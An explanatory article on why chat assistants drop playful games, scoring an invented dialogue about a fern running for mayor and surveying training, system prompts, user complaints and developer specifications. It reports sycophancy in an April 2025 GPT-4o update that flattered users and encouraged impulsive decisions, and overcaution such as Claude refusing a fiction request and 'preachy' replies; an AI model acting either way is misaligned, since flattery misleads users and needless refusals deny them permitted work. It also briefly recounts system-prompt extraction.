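# Why chat assistants can seem guarded or robotic in playful conversation

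## What the behaviour is and how it might be explained

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. People who joke with them often find that the assistant plays along for a turn or two, then goes back to being polite, informative and eager to help. This is the default assistant register (a register is a way of speaking that suits a situation, such as formal, chatty or joking). Sometimes the assistant keeps the exclamation marks and emoji but stops adding to the joke. Users call the result guarded, flat or robotic. Proposed explanations range from how companies train the models to what the person reading the reply expects.

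### An example, with scores

The following dialogue is invented because that makes it easier to change one thing at a time. Published examples also exist, including a care-robot dialogue from Ramnauth and colleagues.

A user writes that her fern, Gerald, is running for mayor and needs a campaign manager. The model accepts the job: "Finally, a candidate with roots in the community! I'm honoured. Before the press asks, has he ever accepted water from a property developer?" The user admits to one incident with a landscaping firm, but says Gerald was being repotted at the time. "Repotted is good," the model answers. "Voters love a fresh start. We'll do the press conference on the windowsill at nine, when the light flatters him. Who are we up against?" The user says it's the ficus in the dentist's waiting room, which everybody in town knows. The model then stops playing along. It writes that a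 strong speech can help any candidate stand out, gives numbered tips on knowing the audience, keeping the message simple and finishing with a call to action, and offers to draft the speech or give advice on caring for ferns.

Gerald's candidacy is the playful premise, the made-up situation that a user proposes and a model can accept, extend or drop. Two separate things happen to it in the replies. Tone is how a reply sounds, and a simple score gives it one point each for playful wording, warmth, an obvious joke, and exclamation marks or emoji. Engagement is how far a reply takes part. It also earns up to four points: for accepting the premise, adding to it, taking up what the user has just written, and leaving the user something to answer. (Time spent in the app, which companies also call engagement, is a different matter.)

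Two other versions of the third reply help separate the scores. A jolly version might read: "Ha, a ficus! I love this so much! This election is going to be un-be-leaf-able!" A deadpan version might read: "The ficus benefits from name recognition among patients. Recommended response: challenge it to a debate in a room without windows, where a fern's tolerance of shade is an advantage. Confirm Gerald's availability on Thursday."

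| Reply | Tone (0–4) | Engagement (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| First: takes the job, asks about the developer | 4 | 4 |
| Second: plans the press conference | 3 | 4 |
| Third, as given: list of speech tips | 0 | 1 |
| Third, jolly version | 4 | 1 |
| Third, deadpan version | 0 | 4 |

The list of tips scores only one point, because its offer of a draft gives the user something to answer. Another reader could score any of these replies a point higher or lower without changing the pattern.

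The gap between the two columns takes two forms. The jolly reply sounds delighted but doesn't engage, so it gives the user nothing to work with. The deadpan reply does engage, despite its flat tone, and many people would find it the funniest of the five. The list of tips has neither a playful tone nor engagement. Tone alone therefore doesn't prove whether the assistant is still playing along.

Research on human joking supports the split. Hay (2001), in *The pragmatics of humor support*, used recordings of natural conversation to show that people support jokes in several ways, including laughing, playing along and contributing more humour. *Triggers of Failure Specific to Humor*, a book chapter on jokes that go wrong, treats laughter as a minimal acknowledgement and more humour as full support. In one of its examples, a morning television host teases a guest who wrote a college guide, pretending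 that viewers want the list of party schools so that they can avoid them. The guest laughs, stumbles and says "I totally agree" twice, but speaks fluently again when the host asks how the guide picks its winner. The model does something similar with the ficus, though the causes may be unrelated.

People who keep such a game going build it together. Kotthoff, in *Joint Construction of Humorous Fictions in Conversation*, describes groups that invent an absurd scene turn by turn, each speaker outdoing the last. In one example, friends swapping stories about mealtimes end up imagining that they feed children only white food, to match the walls the children spit it on. Improvising actors call their rule for this "yes, and", which means accepting what a partner has established and then adding to it. Cho and May (2020), in *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues*, collected thousands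 of such turns to train dialogue systems, arguing that nobody was explicitly training those systems to build common ground with the person they talk to. The engagement score is roughly a "yes, and" score with two points added for attention to the partner.

### What it is easily confused with

This behaviour differs from refusal, in which a model declines to do something and usually gives a reason. The model in the example declines nothing, and it might well continue as campaign manager immediately if asked. Flattery is also a separate fault. It is unearned praise or agreement, it occurs in serious conversations too, and it can improve the tone without increasing engagement. A model playing the campaign manager can engage fully without flattering the user, for example by saying that Gerald is going to lose.

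A joke that fails is also a different case. If the model had proposed a weak slogan for Gerald, it would still have accepted the premise and added to it, and the score would be the same whether or not anyone laughed.

A model that replies seriously to a joke may still have understood it. *Triggers of Failure Specific to Humor* retells a phone call in which one man teases another about watching soap operas in the afternoon, and the other replies seriously that it was a game show. People can recognise a tease and still answer only its literal content. According to Hay, appreciating a joke entails understanding it, and understanding it entails recognising it, but someone can recognise a joke without understanding it, or understand it without appreciating it. A transcript of a flat reply therefore doesn't show which step went wrong.

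The change in the example also has two parts. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposal for evaluating whether AI systems keep a stable identity, distinguishes drift in voice from drift in role. The third reply drops the banter (voice) and turns the campaign manager into a writing adviser (role). A model could do either alone, as in the deadpan reply, which changes the voice but keeps the role.

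### How companies make an assistant

Every stage in the making of an assistant could be where the playfulness gets lost, so the stages need a short description.

Developers first train a network, called a base model, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Because the documents contain many kinds of people, real and fictional, the model can continue text in many voices. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who must keep track of many characters. A base model can even serve as a rudimentary assistant. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after some sample conversations, and the model predicts what the Assistant would write next.

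Post-training then turns that rough character into a particular one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods: imitation of curated conversations, reinforcement learning based on human ratings, and training against a written specification. According to Marks and colleagues, the model still predicts characters after post-training, but one of them has been refined in detail, including its sense of humour. A model's persona is the character it speaks as, whether that is this trained default or one assigned by a prompt.

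Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* dates the idea of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant to late 2021, when Anthropic proposed it more as a thought experiment than as a product. OpenAI showed how to build one in early 2022. That description doesn't include being good company. Developers also have only partial control over the assistant's character. The essay *the void* (2025) argues that the character was badly underspecified at first and that models filled it in partly from what people write about language models. Anthropic similarly concedes in *assistant axis*, its summary of work by Lu and colleagues, that the character's personality depends on associations in the training data that the company does not directly control.

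Two more inputs arrive only when someone uses the model. One is the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or deployer and comes before the user's messages. The other is the conversation history, which grows with each turn and is part of the input for every new reply.

### Seven candidate explanations

Preference training is the part of post-training that rewards replies which human or automated judges rate higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Judges may unknowingly favour text that looks familiar, a tendency that *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) discusses as typicality bias. If so, each comparison nudges the model towards conventional replies, such as a numbered list of speech tips, and away from unusual ones, such as a debate between houseplants. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. If this explanation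 is right, a tuned model should be flatter than its own base model, even with no system prompt and from the first turn. That difference alone wouldn't show that preference training is the cause, because models also learn from curated conversations during post-training, which could flatten their replies before any judge is involved. Comparing snapshots taken just before and just after preference training would show which step is responsible.

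The guarded manner may also result from deliberate character design, in which developers decide how playful the assistant should be and train it accordingly. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains personas from lists of traits written in the first person. Its humorous persona is "not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", provided the teasing stays respectful, and the same list asks for improvisation and attention to timing. A company could also leave such traits out, or qualify them so heavily that they have little effect. If this explanation is right, the manner should change when a new model comes out and hold steady in between, and companies with different ideas of a good assistant should release noticeably different ones. Typicality bias would instead push all companies in the same direction, to the extent that their judges share the same taste.

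System prompts alone could produce this gap between tone and engagement. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) contains sample prompts, written for research, for an assistant that is "playful yet capable". One adds that helpfulness must always come first, and another permits humour "never at the expense of clarity or usefulness". A model that follows such instructions literally could well make a joke and then give the speech tips, so that it sounds playful but doesn't join in the user's game.

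The instructions can also change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how the operator of an application can insert a system message partway through, for instance to change the persona or add a reminder that lasts a single turn. Such messages outrank the user's. If these instructions explain the guardedness, the same model should behave differently in different products, and its behaviour should change suddenly at the turn where a reminder is inserted. It is easy to observe Claude without the prompt used in Anthropic's apps, because according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt updates for those apps do not apply to its programming interface (API). It is harder to find out all the instructions the apps use. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable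 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, and the model described further blocks of instructions for particular features, which Willison points out Anthropic has not published.

Fading instructions are a matter of arithmetic inside the network. To produce each new token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to one. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) defines the system prompt's share as the sum of the weights on its own tokens:

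π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

Here n is the length of the system prompt in tokens, and α(t,i) is the weight on token i when the input has reached t tokens. If the network spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would receive a fifth of the weight in a 1,000-token conversation and a fiftieth in a 10,000-token one. These figures are only illustrative, because real networks do not spread attention evenly. The hypothesis is that the model follows the instruction less closely as the prompt's share of attention shrinks.

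Persona drift is a change, in any direction, in a persona's manner over a conversation. If fading is the cause, the drift should be gradual, turn by turn, and should stop or reverse when someone restates the instruction. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, restate it either by inserting the whole persona description again or by adding a two-sentence reminder of it. Fading alone does not explain where the model drifts to. A return to default, in which an assigned style slides towards the default assistant register, requires a default that training has already put there. Fading also fits the example badly, because by the third reply Gerald's campaign is only a few lines old and hardly any text has followed it.

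Chat assistants may sound guarded in play because they are cautious about harm. Hay notes that fully supporting a joke implies agreement with its message, which is why teasing is delicate. *Triggers of Failure Specific to Humor* describes a radio host whose guest jokes that he could reveal how the host got his job. If the host denies it, he looks humourless, and if he plays along, some listeners may believe it, so he laughs quietly and calls it a strange joke. A model trained to avoid harm could face a similar problem when a game touches on violence, drugs or a real politician, and it could respond flatly without refusing. If so, its replies should flatten near risky topics and stay lively elsewhere. Comparing two nearly identical games would test this, one in which Gerald debates the ficus and one in which he has it poisoned. Caution does little to explain the original game, with its press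 conference on a windowsill, unless the model is cautious about almost everything.

The simplest possible explanation is limited skill at humour. Answering a joke with another joke requires invention on the spot, which returning a greeting does not. A model that cannot come up with a joke might fall back on what it does well. If so, it should also fail when the user explicitly asks it to be funny. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models in this way with Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. If a model does well at Oogiri but still sounds robotic in conversation, the cause is probably something else, though not certainly, because writing a good one-liner is different from keeping a fiction of the kind Kotthoff describes coherent over ten turns.

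The last possible explanation is user expectation. People interpret words according to who they think they are talking to, and they may expect little wit from a machine. If this explanation is right, they should judge the same text differently when told it comes from a chatbot rather than a person. In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) recorded volunteers' brain activity while giving them identical Mandarin puns, telling some that the sender was a chatbot and others that it was a fellow human.

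*Why Aren't Human-Bot Conversations More Engaging?* (2025) suggests why the label might matter even to someone who enjoys the joke. Its writer found a chatbot's quip about Zen funny but felt no wish to answer it, and attributed this to chatbots' shortcomings as social allies, since they lack long-term memory, good or bad opinions of others, and influence in the real world. Expectation could make a lively reply seem hollow, but it cannot explain why an assistant responds to a press conference on a windowsill with a list of speech tips, because there the text itself has changed.

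All seven explanations can be true at once, and they can make one another harder to detect. For example, a companion app's system prompt might specify a playful voice. Over a long conversation, the instruction loses its effect and the model returns to its default manner, which preference training had already flattened and its designers found acceptable. A user who expected a machine to be dull notices sooner than most. An investigator who restates the instruction will see the playfulness return and may blame the fading instruction alone, although the model would not have become dull if its default manner weren't flat. Differences between companies' assistants can be misread in the same way, because they look like character design but could come entirely from system prompts. Comparing the models without those prompts would help separate the two causes.

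## Reports from people who use the products

When a company updates its assistant, the way it replies changes for millions of people within a day or so. They go on making the same sorts of jokes, so a jump in complaints suggests that something in the update caused it. Each update is a natural experiment, though a rough one, because other things can change at the same time. ChatGPT has the fullest public record. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner about a dozen times between April 2025 and August 2026 and described most of the changes in writing.

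### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the fault to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

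OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

This is unusually direct evidence that training on people's ratings can change an assistant's manner. But the change was the opposite of what playful users complain about. Typicality bias should make replies flatter, while these ratings seem to have made them gushing. Users also give a thumbs-up to one reply at a time, and a compliment that pleases them once may annoy them by the tenth turn. Preference training can apparently make the tone warmer or cooler, depending on who judges the replies and what they are shown.

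OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, which was much quicker than retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "maintain professionalism". Willison first blamed the old wording, then added a correction after OpenAI said it wasn't the cause and other observers said the line had been there for much longer. So a suspicious line in a system prompt is weak evidence by itself of what caused a model's behavior. The new wording could still affect playful conversation, such as a joke about a fern, because only the old prompt included an instruction to talk the way the user talks.

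### The launch of GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes several complaints that followed. Some people had lost a working routine. Others suspected that ChatGPT's new router, which chose a model for each request without showing which, was sending them to cheaper ones. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. One of them wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that its warmth had felt human. On 10 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would return.

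Altman also promised to change GPT-5 itself. In *OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT's personality*, Griffin (2025) quotes him as aiming for a personality warmer than the current one "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". The update came about a week after GPT-5's launch. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI said that users had found GPT-5 too formal and that it would add small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". The company's internal tests showed no rise in flattery.

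Those touches affect only tone. If the model had put "Great start!" before its list of speech tips for Gerald, the reply would have scored a point higher for warmth but no higher for engagement.

The replies that Tom's Guide collected were hostile, but they came from people who didn't want warmth. One wanted the model to dispense information "parsimoniously". Another complained that the change favored people who get attached to AI over those who use it as a tool. People who missed GPT-4o often described something that a friendly phrase could not replace. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes X posts under #keep4o, a hashtag users adopted to campaign for the model's return. One user accused GPT-5 of deflecting blame and ignoring users' emotions. Another asked why OpenAI was getting rid of creativity, and a third valued GPT-4o for "continuity, trust,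 and healing". These complaints are mainly about how the model took part in a conversation, and about a shared history that the new model lacked.

TechRadar (2026) reports that users at first found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic compared with GPT-4o. Both descriptions would fit the jolly reply about the ficus, even though they seem contradictory.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

The router could produce the pattern in the Gerald example, where a lively partner suddenly turns sober. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models partway through a conversation when it touched on sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give signs of acute distress as an example of a trigger. If Gerald's owner joked that losing the election would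 kill her, the next reply she received could in principle come from a different model, and a transcript copied from the screen might not show the change.

GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025 with a more conversational tone and more preset styles, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The table continues the sequence in 2026, paraphrasing OpenAI's descriptions. The August entry comes from OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the October entry from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and the rest from the model release notes.

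| Date in 2026 | Model | How OpenAI described the change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone (a change to the system prompt) |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded in tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
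| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers, with a more consistent tone between quick and slow replies |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Text combined with visuals and interactive elements |

The January and February changes came nineteen days apart and seem to conflict. On the day of the February update, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting the coming retirement of GPT-4o, partly because they found the newer model cold. A February complaint about GPT-5.2 could be about the January prompt, the February update or the underlying model.

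OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure partly reflects who had access, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models. OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and it listed "overly cautious or preachy responses" among the things it still had to fix in ChatGPT.

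OpenAI described its 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant as more natural, but *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, called the model "corporate, repetitive, and robotic". The post complains of forced kindness wrapped around disclaimers, and of replies that ignore half of what the user wrote. Without a transcript, nobody can check whether the replies ignored anything.

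GPT-6 began to reach ordinary chats on 7 October. The Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans have the Sol version, and the free plan and the paid Go plan have Luna. The announcement covers diagrams, calculators and playable games inside the conversation, but has nothing about tone or whether GPT-6 is any better at keeping up a running joke.

### Claude, and complaints in the other direction

In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes working on a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 objected to presenting such material as fact. Grush explained that it was fiction and that the aliens' evidence might turn out to be forged, but the model still refused. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation, it went through the scenario without objecting.

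This was a refusal rather than a flat reply, but the second attempt matters for both faults because a model can respond differently to the same input. Someone who tries a joke once before an update and once after it may be seeing chance variation. Only repeated attempts before and after the update could rule that out.

Grush suspects that Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the US government called another of its models, Fable 5, a security risk. His evidence is the timing, but his own experience only partly fits the theory. He had the most trouble with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and the least with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If Anthropic had tightened safeguards on every model at once, those two should have been affected as well. In a poll attached to the article, which received 168 votes, 36% of respondents said that Claude had become far too preachy, 14% reported a problem once or twice,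 and 39% reported none. People who open an article with that headline are probably more annoyed with Claude than most users are.

Other people find assistants too eager to please. In *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, Eastwood (2026) complains that asking the AI to stop only makes it snivel, and compares the smoothness of the experience to Botox. Platformer's columnist, who never grew attached to GPT-4o, disliked its formulaic habit of saying that something was not one thing but another.

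Some of the disagreement is about taste. When OpenAI makes ChatGPT warmer for everyone, people who wanted a terse tool get a worse product, and they complain online too.

### Two transcripts

Few complaints include enough of the conversation to score. One exception is *Patterns of Conversational Inertia Across Models*, a forum post with excerpts from its writer's long conversation in Russian with GPT-5.2. They were discussing how companies train models on human ratings, and the writer had said that this was "just chatting". Even so, the model said that the writer was testing its behaviour. When the writer denied it, the model admitted that it had projected an intention onto them, then explained why the conversation would still look like a test to a model. It thanked the writer for pointing out the mistake so calmly and offered some ways to continue.

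The writer said the model's reply sounded very templated. The model agreed, pointed out its stock social phrases, and offered two more ways to continue. The writer replied, "Template again." The model explained that it had again offered a choice of directions. At one point the writer counted the thirteenth "if you want" of the conversation.

The tone is courteous and a little warm throughout, with no jokes, so it earns perhaps one point out of four. Engagement is harder to score. The model always responds to the user's exact words and gives the user something to answer, which earns two points. But it never accepts the user's one proposal, to chat without a purpose, so it can't build on it. A reply such as "Caught. What got you thinking about this?" would have been shorter and scored higher.

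The post attributes this loop to training on human ratings, but the excerpts could have other explanations. The conversation was about how models talk, so an analysis of the model's own phrasing was arguably on topic. The model may have continued its own pattern, since each templated reply stays in the conversation history. The writer also faults the model for not tolerating silence, although a chat model has to reply to every message. The writer lost access to the account and can't supply the rest of the log. One forum commenter complained that it was unclear what the writer was testing or how.

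Still, OpenAI tried to reduce the phrase "If you want…" in GPT-5.3 Instant with its 16 March update, which suggests the habit was common and that this user hadn't provoked it. The related habit of closing with an offer continued until at least August, when one of OpenAI's showcase replies from GPT-5.6 Sol ended with "Want me to?"

The writer also showed a draft of the post to Claude Sonnet 4.5, described the work to Grok 4.1, and showed Gemini 3 Pro a draft of an accompanying gallery. All three gave unsolicited advice. That proves little, since people usually comment on drafts they are shown. The replies to the writer's objections are more informative. Grok agreed that its advice had been unsolicited, then offered to help highlight the key points. Gemini's reply admitted the same fault and suggested that the writer exhibit its previous reply in the gallery as "Artifact D". The writer counts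 this as another case of the same reflex, but it could equally be a good "yes, and", because the suggestion went along with the writer's project and added to it.

OpenAI supplied the other transcript to advertise the August update. A user asks whether it's possible to cycle across San Francisco after work "without getting soaked", then adds that the ride will start at about 5:30. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, is chattier, with phrases such as "rolling out" and "I'd go for it", but its second reply largely repeats the forecast from the first in bullet points. GPT-5.6 Sol is plainer and uses the start time to update its advice in a few sentences. The livelier reply makes less use of what the user has just written, as did the jolly reply about the ficus.

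OpenAI chose this example to make the new model look good, and nobody in it is joking. The same preference for focused answers could make a game worse. The model's question about whether Gerald had ever accepted water from a property developer was funny because it added an unnecessary detail.

### Studies that count complaints

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the Harvard study of September 2026, which compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and the 30 days after two chatbot updates. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from forums devoted to ChatGPT and to Replika, an app that offers AI companions. The ChatGPT update was the launch of GPT-5. The Replika update abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The researchers classified each post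 by sentiment and main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum, and posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also rose. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. De Freitas (2024) calls this experience identity discontinuity in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas notes that these language markers can't replace clinical assessments and that people who post on Reddit may be unusually heavy users.

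The design makes it hard to dismiss the complaints as the usual grumbling on any large forum, because the same forums were calmer a month earlier. It is less useful for identifying what upset people. Replika's users had lost one known function, but ChatGPT's users got a new model with a different manner and lost the ability to choose the old one at the same time.

Lai's study of #keep4o covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as the others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to mention grief or betrayal. Part of the protest was therefore about how OpenAI made the switch, and might have happened even if users had enjoyed talking to GPT-5.

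Wu's study covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the same hashtag up to the end of March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 30.6% cited its interaction style or the quality of its responses, a category that includes naturalness, empathy and understanding of context. Only about one in ten of the posts in that category gave no other reason, and 42% also cited trust or a continuing relationship. Humour has no category of its own, so the study can't show how many people missed joking with GPT-4o.

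Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 700 million a week in August 2025. People who liked GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to post under #keep4o. The posts also describe the replies without reproducing the conversations, so a word like "cold" could refer to missing emoji, a dropped joke or a refusal.

### What the timing favours

The timing of the complaints fits explanations that attribute coldness to changes the company makes. Complaints about coldness surged when GPT-5 arrived, and OpenAI responded by adjusting the model's warmth. Altman said he wanted a personality somewhere between two existing models, which shows that the company treats warmth as something it can set. This supports the explanation that the character is designed deliberately, at least for tone. OpenAI has also used system prompts to control tone, with one that reduced flattery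 overnight in April 2025 and another that made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January 2026.

Instructions fading over a long conversation would not explain the timing of the complaints well, because conversations did not suddenly get longer on 7 August 2025. Fading could still make individual conversations worse, but complaints would rarely show it because hardly anyone notes the turn at which replies became flat. Limited skill at humour could explain the reaction to GPT-5 only if GPT-5 was worse at it than the old model. Some users did find GPT-5 less creative, but none of these reports compares the two models on the same jokes.

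Caution about harm is a better-supported explanation in sensitive conversations, where OpenAI acknowledged both the router and the preachy replies. Nothing in the record links this caution to harmless games, unless a joke resembles distress.

The timing doesn't show whether preference training or character design is responsible, because both take effect when a new model comes out. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own training process, could say only that several changes had probably combined to produce the flattery of April 2025. The timing also doesn't rule out user expectations as a cause. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and people used to its habits might have found any successor cold.

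It would help to have readers compare both models' replies to the same jokes without knowing which model wrote each one. This is no longer possible with the GPT-4o that people were mourning, because OpenAI removed the continually updated version from its API on 17 February 2026, according to Wu. The latest fixed version still available dates from November 2024.

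## What developers tell their models about humour and tone

OpenAI instructs its models to use "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit" in the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave (OpenAI, 2025, version dated 27 October 2025). This suggests that OpenAI does not want a flat assistant. But the same document makes a professional tone the default, so people on either side of the argument about character design can quote it.

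Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Anthropic also publishes system prompts for the Claude apps, and xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot, Grok. These texts are the closest thing outsiders have to a record of what the companies intended.

### How the text reaches the model

A specification works mainly through training. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's specification as partly an account of current behaviour and partly a target that the company trains its models towards and evaluates them against. A rule about wit could, for instance, guide the people who write sample replies or the automated judge that scores them. The model picks up habits from this training and keeps them in conversations where the rule doesn't appear.

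Training can embed such a text deeply in a model, as Claude's constitution shows. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The full text, which Anthropic released in January 2026, is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the model's published system prompt. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

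Changing such habits takes more training, but a new system prompt takes effect in the next conversation. In May 2025, someone at xAI bypassed the company's review process and changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI responded by tightening its controls and publishing the prompts.

The prompts xAI published didn't establish which instructions Grok received. After Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, xAI blamed a prompt containing the words "You tell it like it is", but Willison searched the history of the published prompts and couldn't find that text.

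Anthropic's record is also incomplete. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used when web search is turned on.

Even an incomplete record of system prompts can rule out some explanations for a change in tone. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes entries for 30 October and 9 November 2026, and the passages on tone are identical in both. If a user found Opus 5 colder on 10 November than a few days earlier, a change in that published wording could not be the reason.

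### What the rules cover

The table compares the Model Spec with the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November.

| Topic | OpenAI: Model Spec | Anthropic: Opus 5 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | Wit and playfulness where they suit the context | A request's playfulness is no reason to decline it; wary of jokes built on stereotypes |
| Matching the user's tone | Professional by default, casual when the user is casual | Warm; swears only if the user asks or swears a lot |
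| Emoji | In the examples, fine after "yooooooooo" but not after "Hello." | No rule |
| Role-play | Untrue statements are fine in fiction and role-play | Writes about fictional characters but avoids real, named public figures |
| Stepping out of character | No needless reminders that it is an AI, but no pretending to have feelings | No general rule; raises concerns if the user seems to be losing touch with reality |
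| Flattery | Friendly without being saccharine | Kind, but willing to disagree |
| Closing offers | Fine after "thank you", wrong after "talk to you later" | No more than one question per reply; doesn't try to keep a user who is leaving |

The Model Spec's rules come with sample replies that OpenAI labels as compliant or as violations, and these are often more informative than the rules. When a user tells the assistant that it is their favourite AI, the compliant reply begins "Your secret's safe with me!" In the reply marked as a violation, the assistant says that being a favourite doesn't mean much to a large language model, which is the kind of guarded answer that users complain about.

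Other samples leave little room for lively replies. In one, a user writes on a Sunday night that they are already dreading Monday. One reply casts Monday as a villain to outsmart and suggests bribing yourself with a latte and declaring a day for your comfiest socks. OpenAI marks it as a violation because it "is not subtle". The compliant reply says the Sunday evening gloom is "real" and suggests having a small thing to look forward to. That seems fair, since the user was not clearly joking. But a judge trained on this pair might also penalise flourishes when the user is joking. The model would then learn to hold back, even though the rule was meant to encourage wit.

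An example about encryption leaves a similarly narrow range of acceptable tone. One reply is accurate, but OpenAI considers it dry. Another, which describes the exchange of keys as an "intricate mathematical dance," is performative in OpenAI's view. The compliant reply falls between them, and the difference is slight enough that two careful readers might sort the three differently.

OpenAI tells the assistant not to change the way it speaks during a conversation unless the user asks, which comes close to forbidding a return to its default style. In the example, a user has asked for the voice of an old lady and then wants the question put more intelligently, and the assistant should rephrase it in the old lady's voice. However, the rule is in the section on audio and video and is mainly about accents and voices.

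Anthropic's prompts have fewer examples and more instructions about prose. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to prefer short, direct sentences to "compressed or clever phrasing", and generally not to quote or paraphrase the user. These rules probably target habits that annoy people in serious answers. They suit jokes poorly, because puns are compressed and clever, and players in a game like Gerald's keep reusing each other's words. The model did this in the earlier dialogue when it said "Repotted is good".

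The prompts also differ between models. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a rule against formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because it makes them sound more formal. The Opus 5 prompt has no such rule and allows lists when the content is complicated enough. The Fable 5.1 prompt also requires every word to be "different and additive". That would rule out most speech tips, but perhaps also the question of whether Gerald had ever accepted water from a property developer.

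A rule's removal is hard to interpret. In *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, the blogger jsynowiec reports that Anthropic removed an instruction against flattery, and interprets the differences between models, such as the lack of a "warm tone" instruction for Haiku, as deliberate choices of persona. That may be right, but Anthropic might also have removed the flattery rule because training had made it unnecessary. New prohibitions are a little easier to interpret, since a company has little reason to forbid something its model never does. Fable 5.1's prompt includes an instruction to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly", and Willison notes that this addresses a common complaint.

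### Changes partway through a chat

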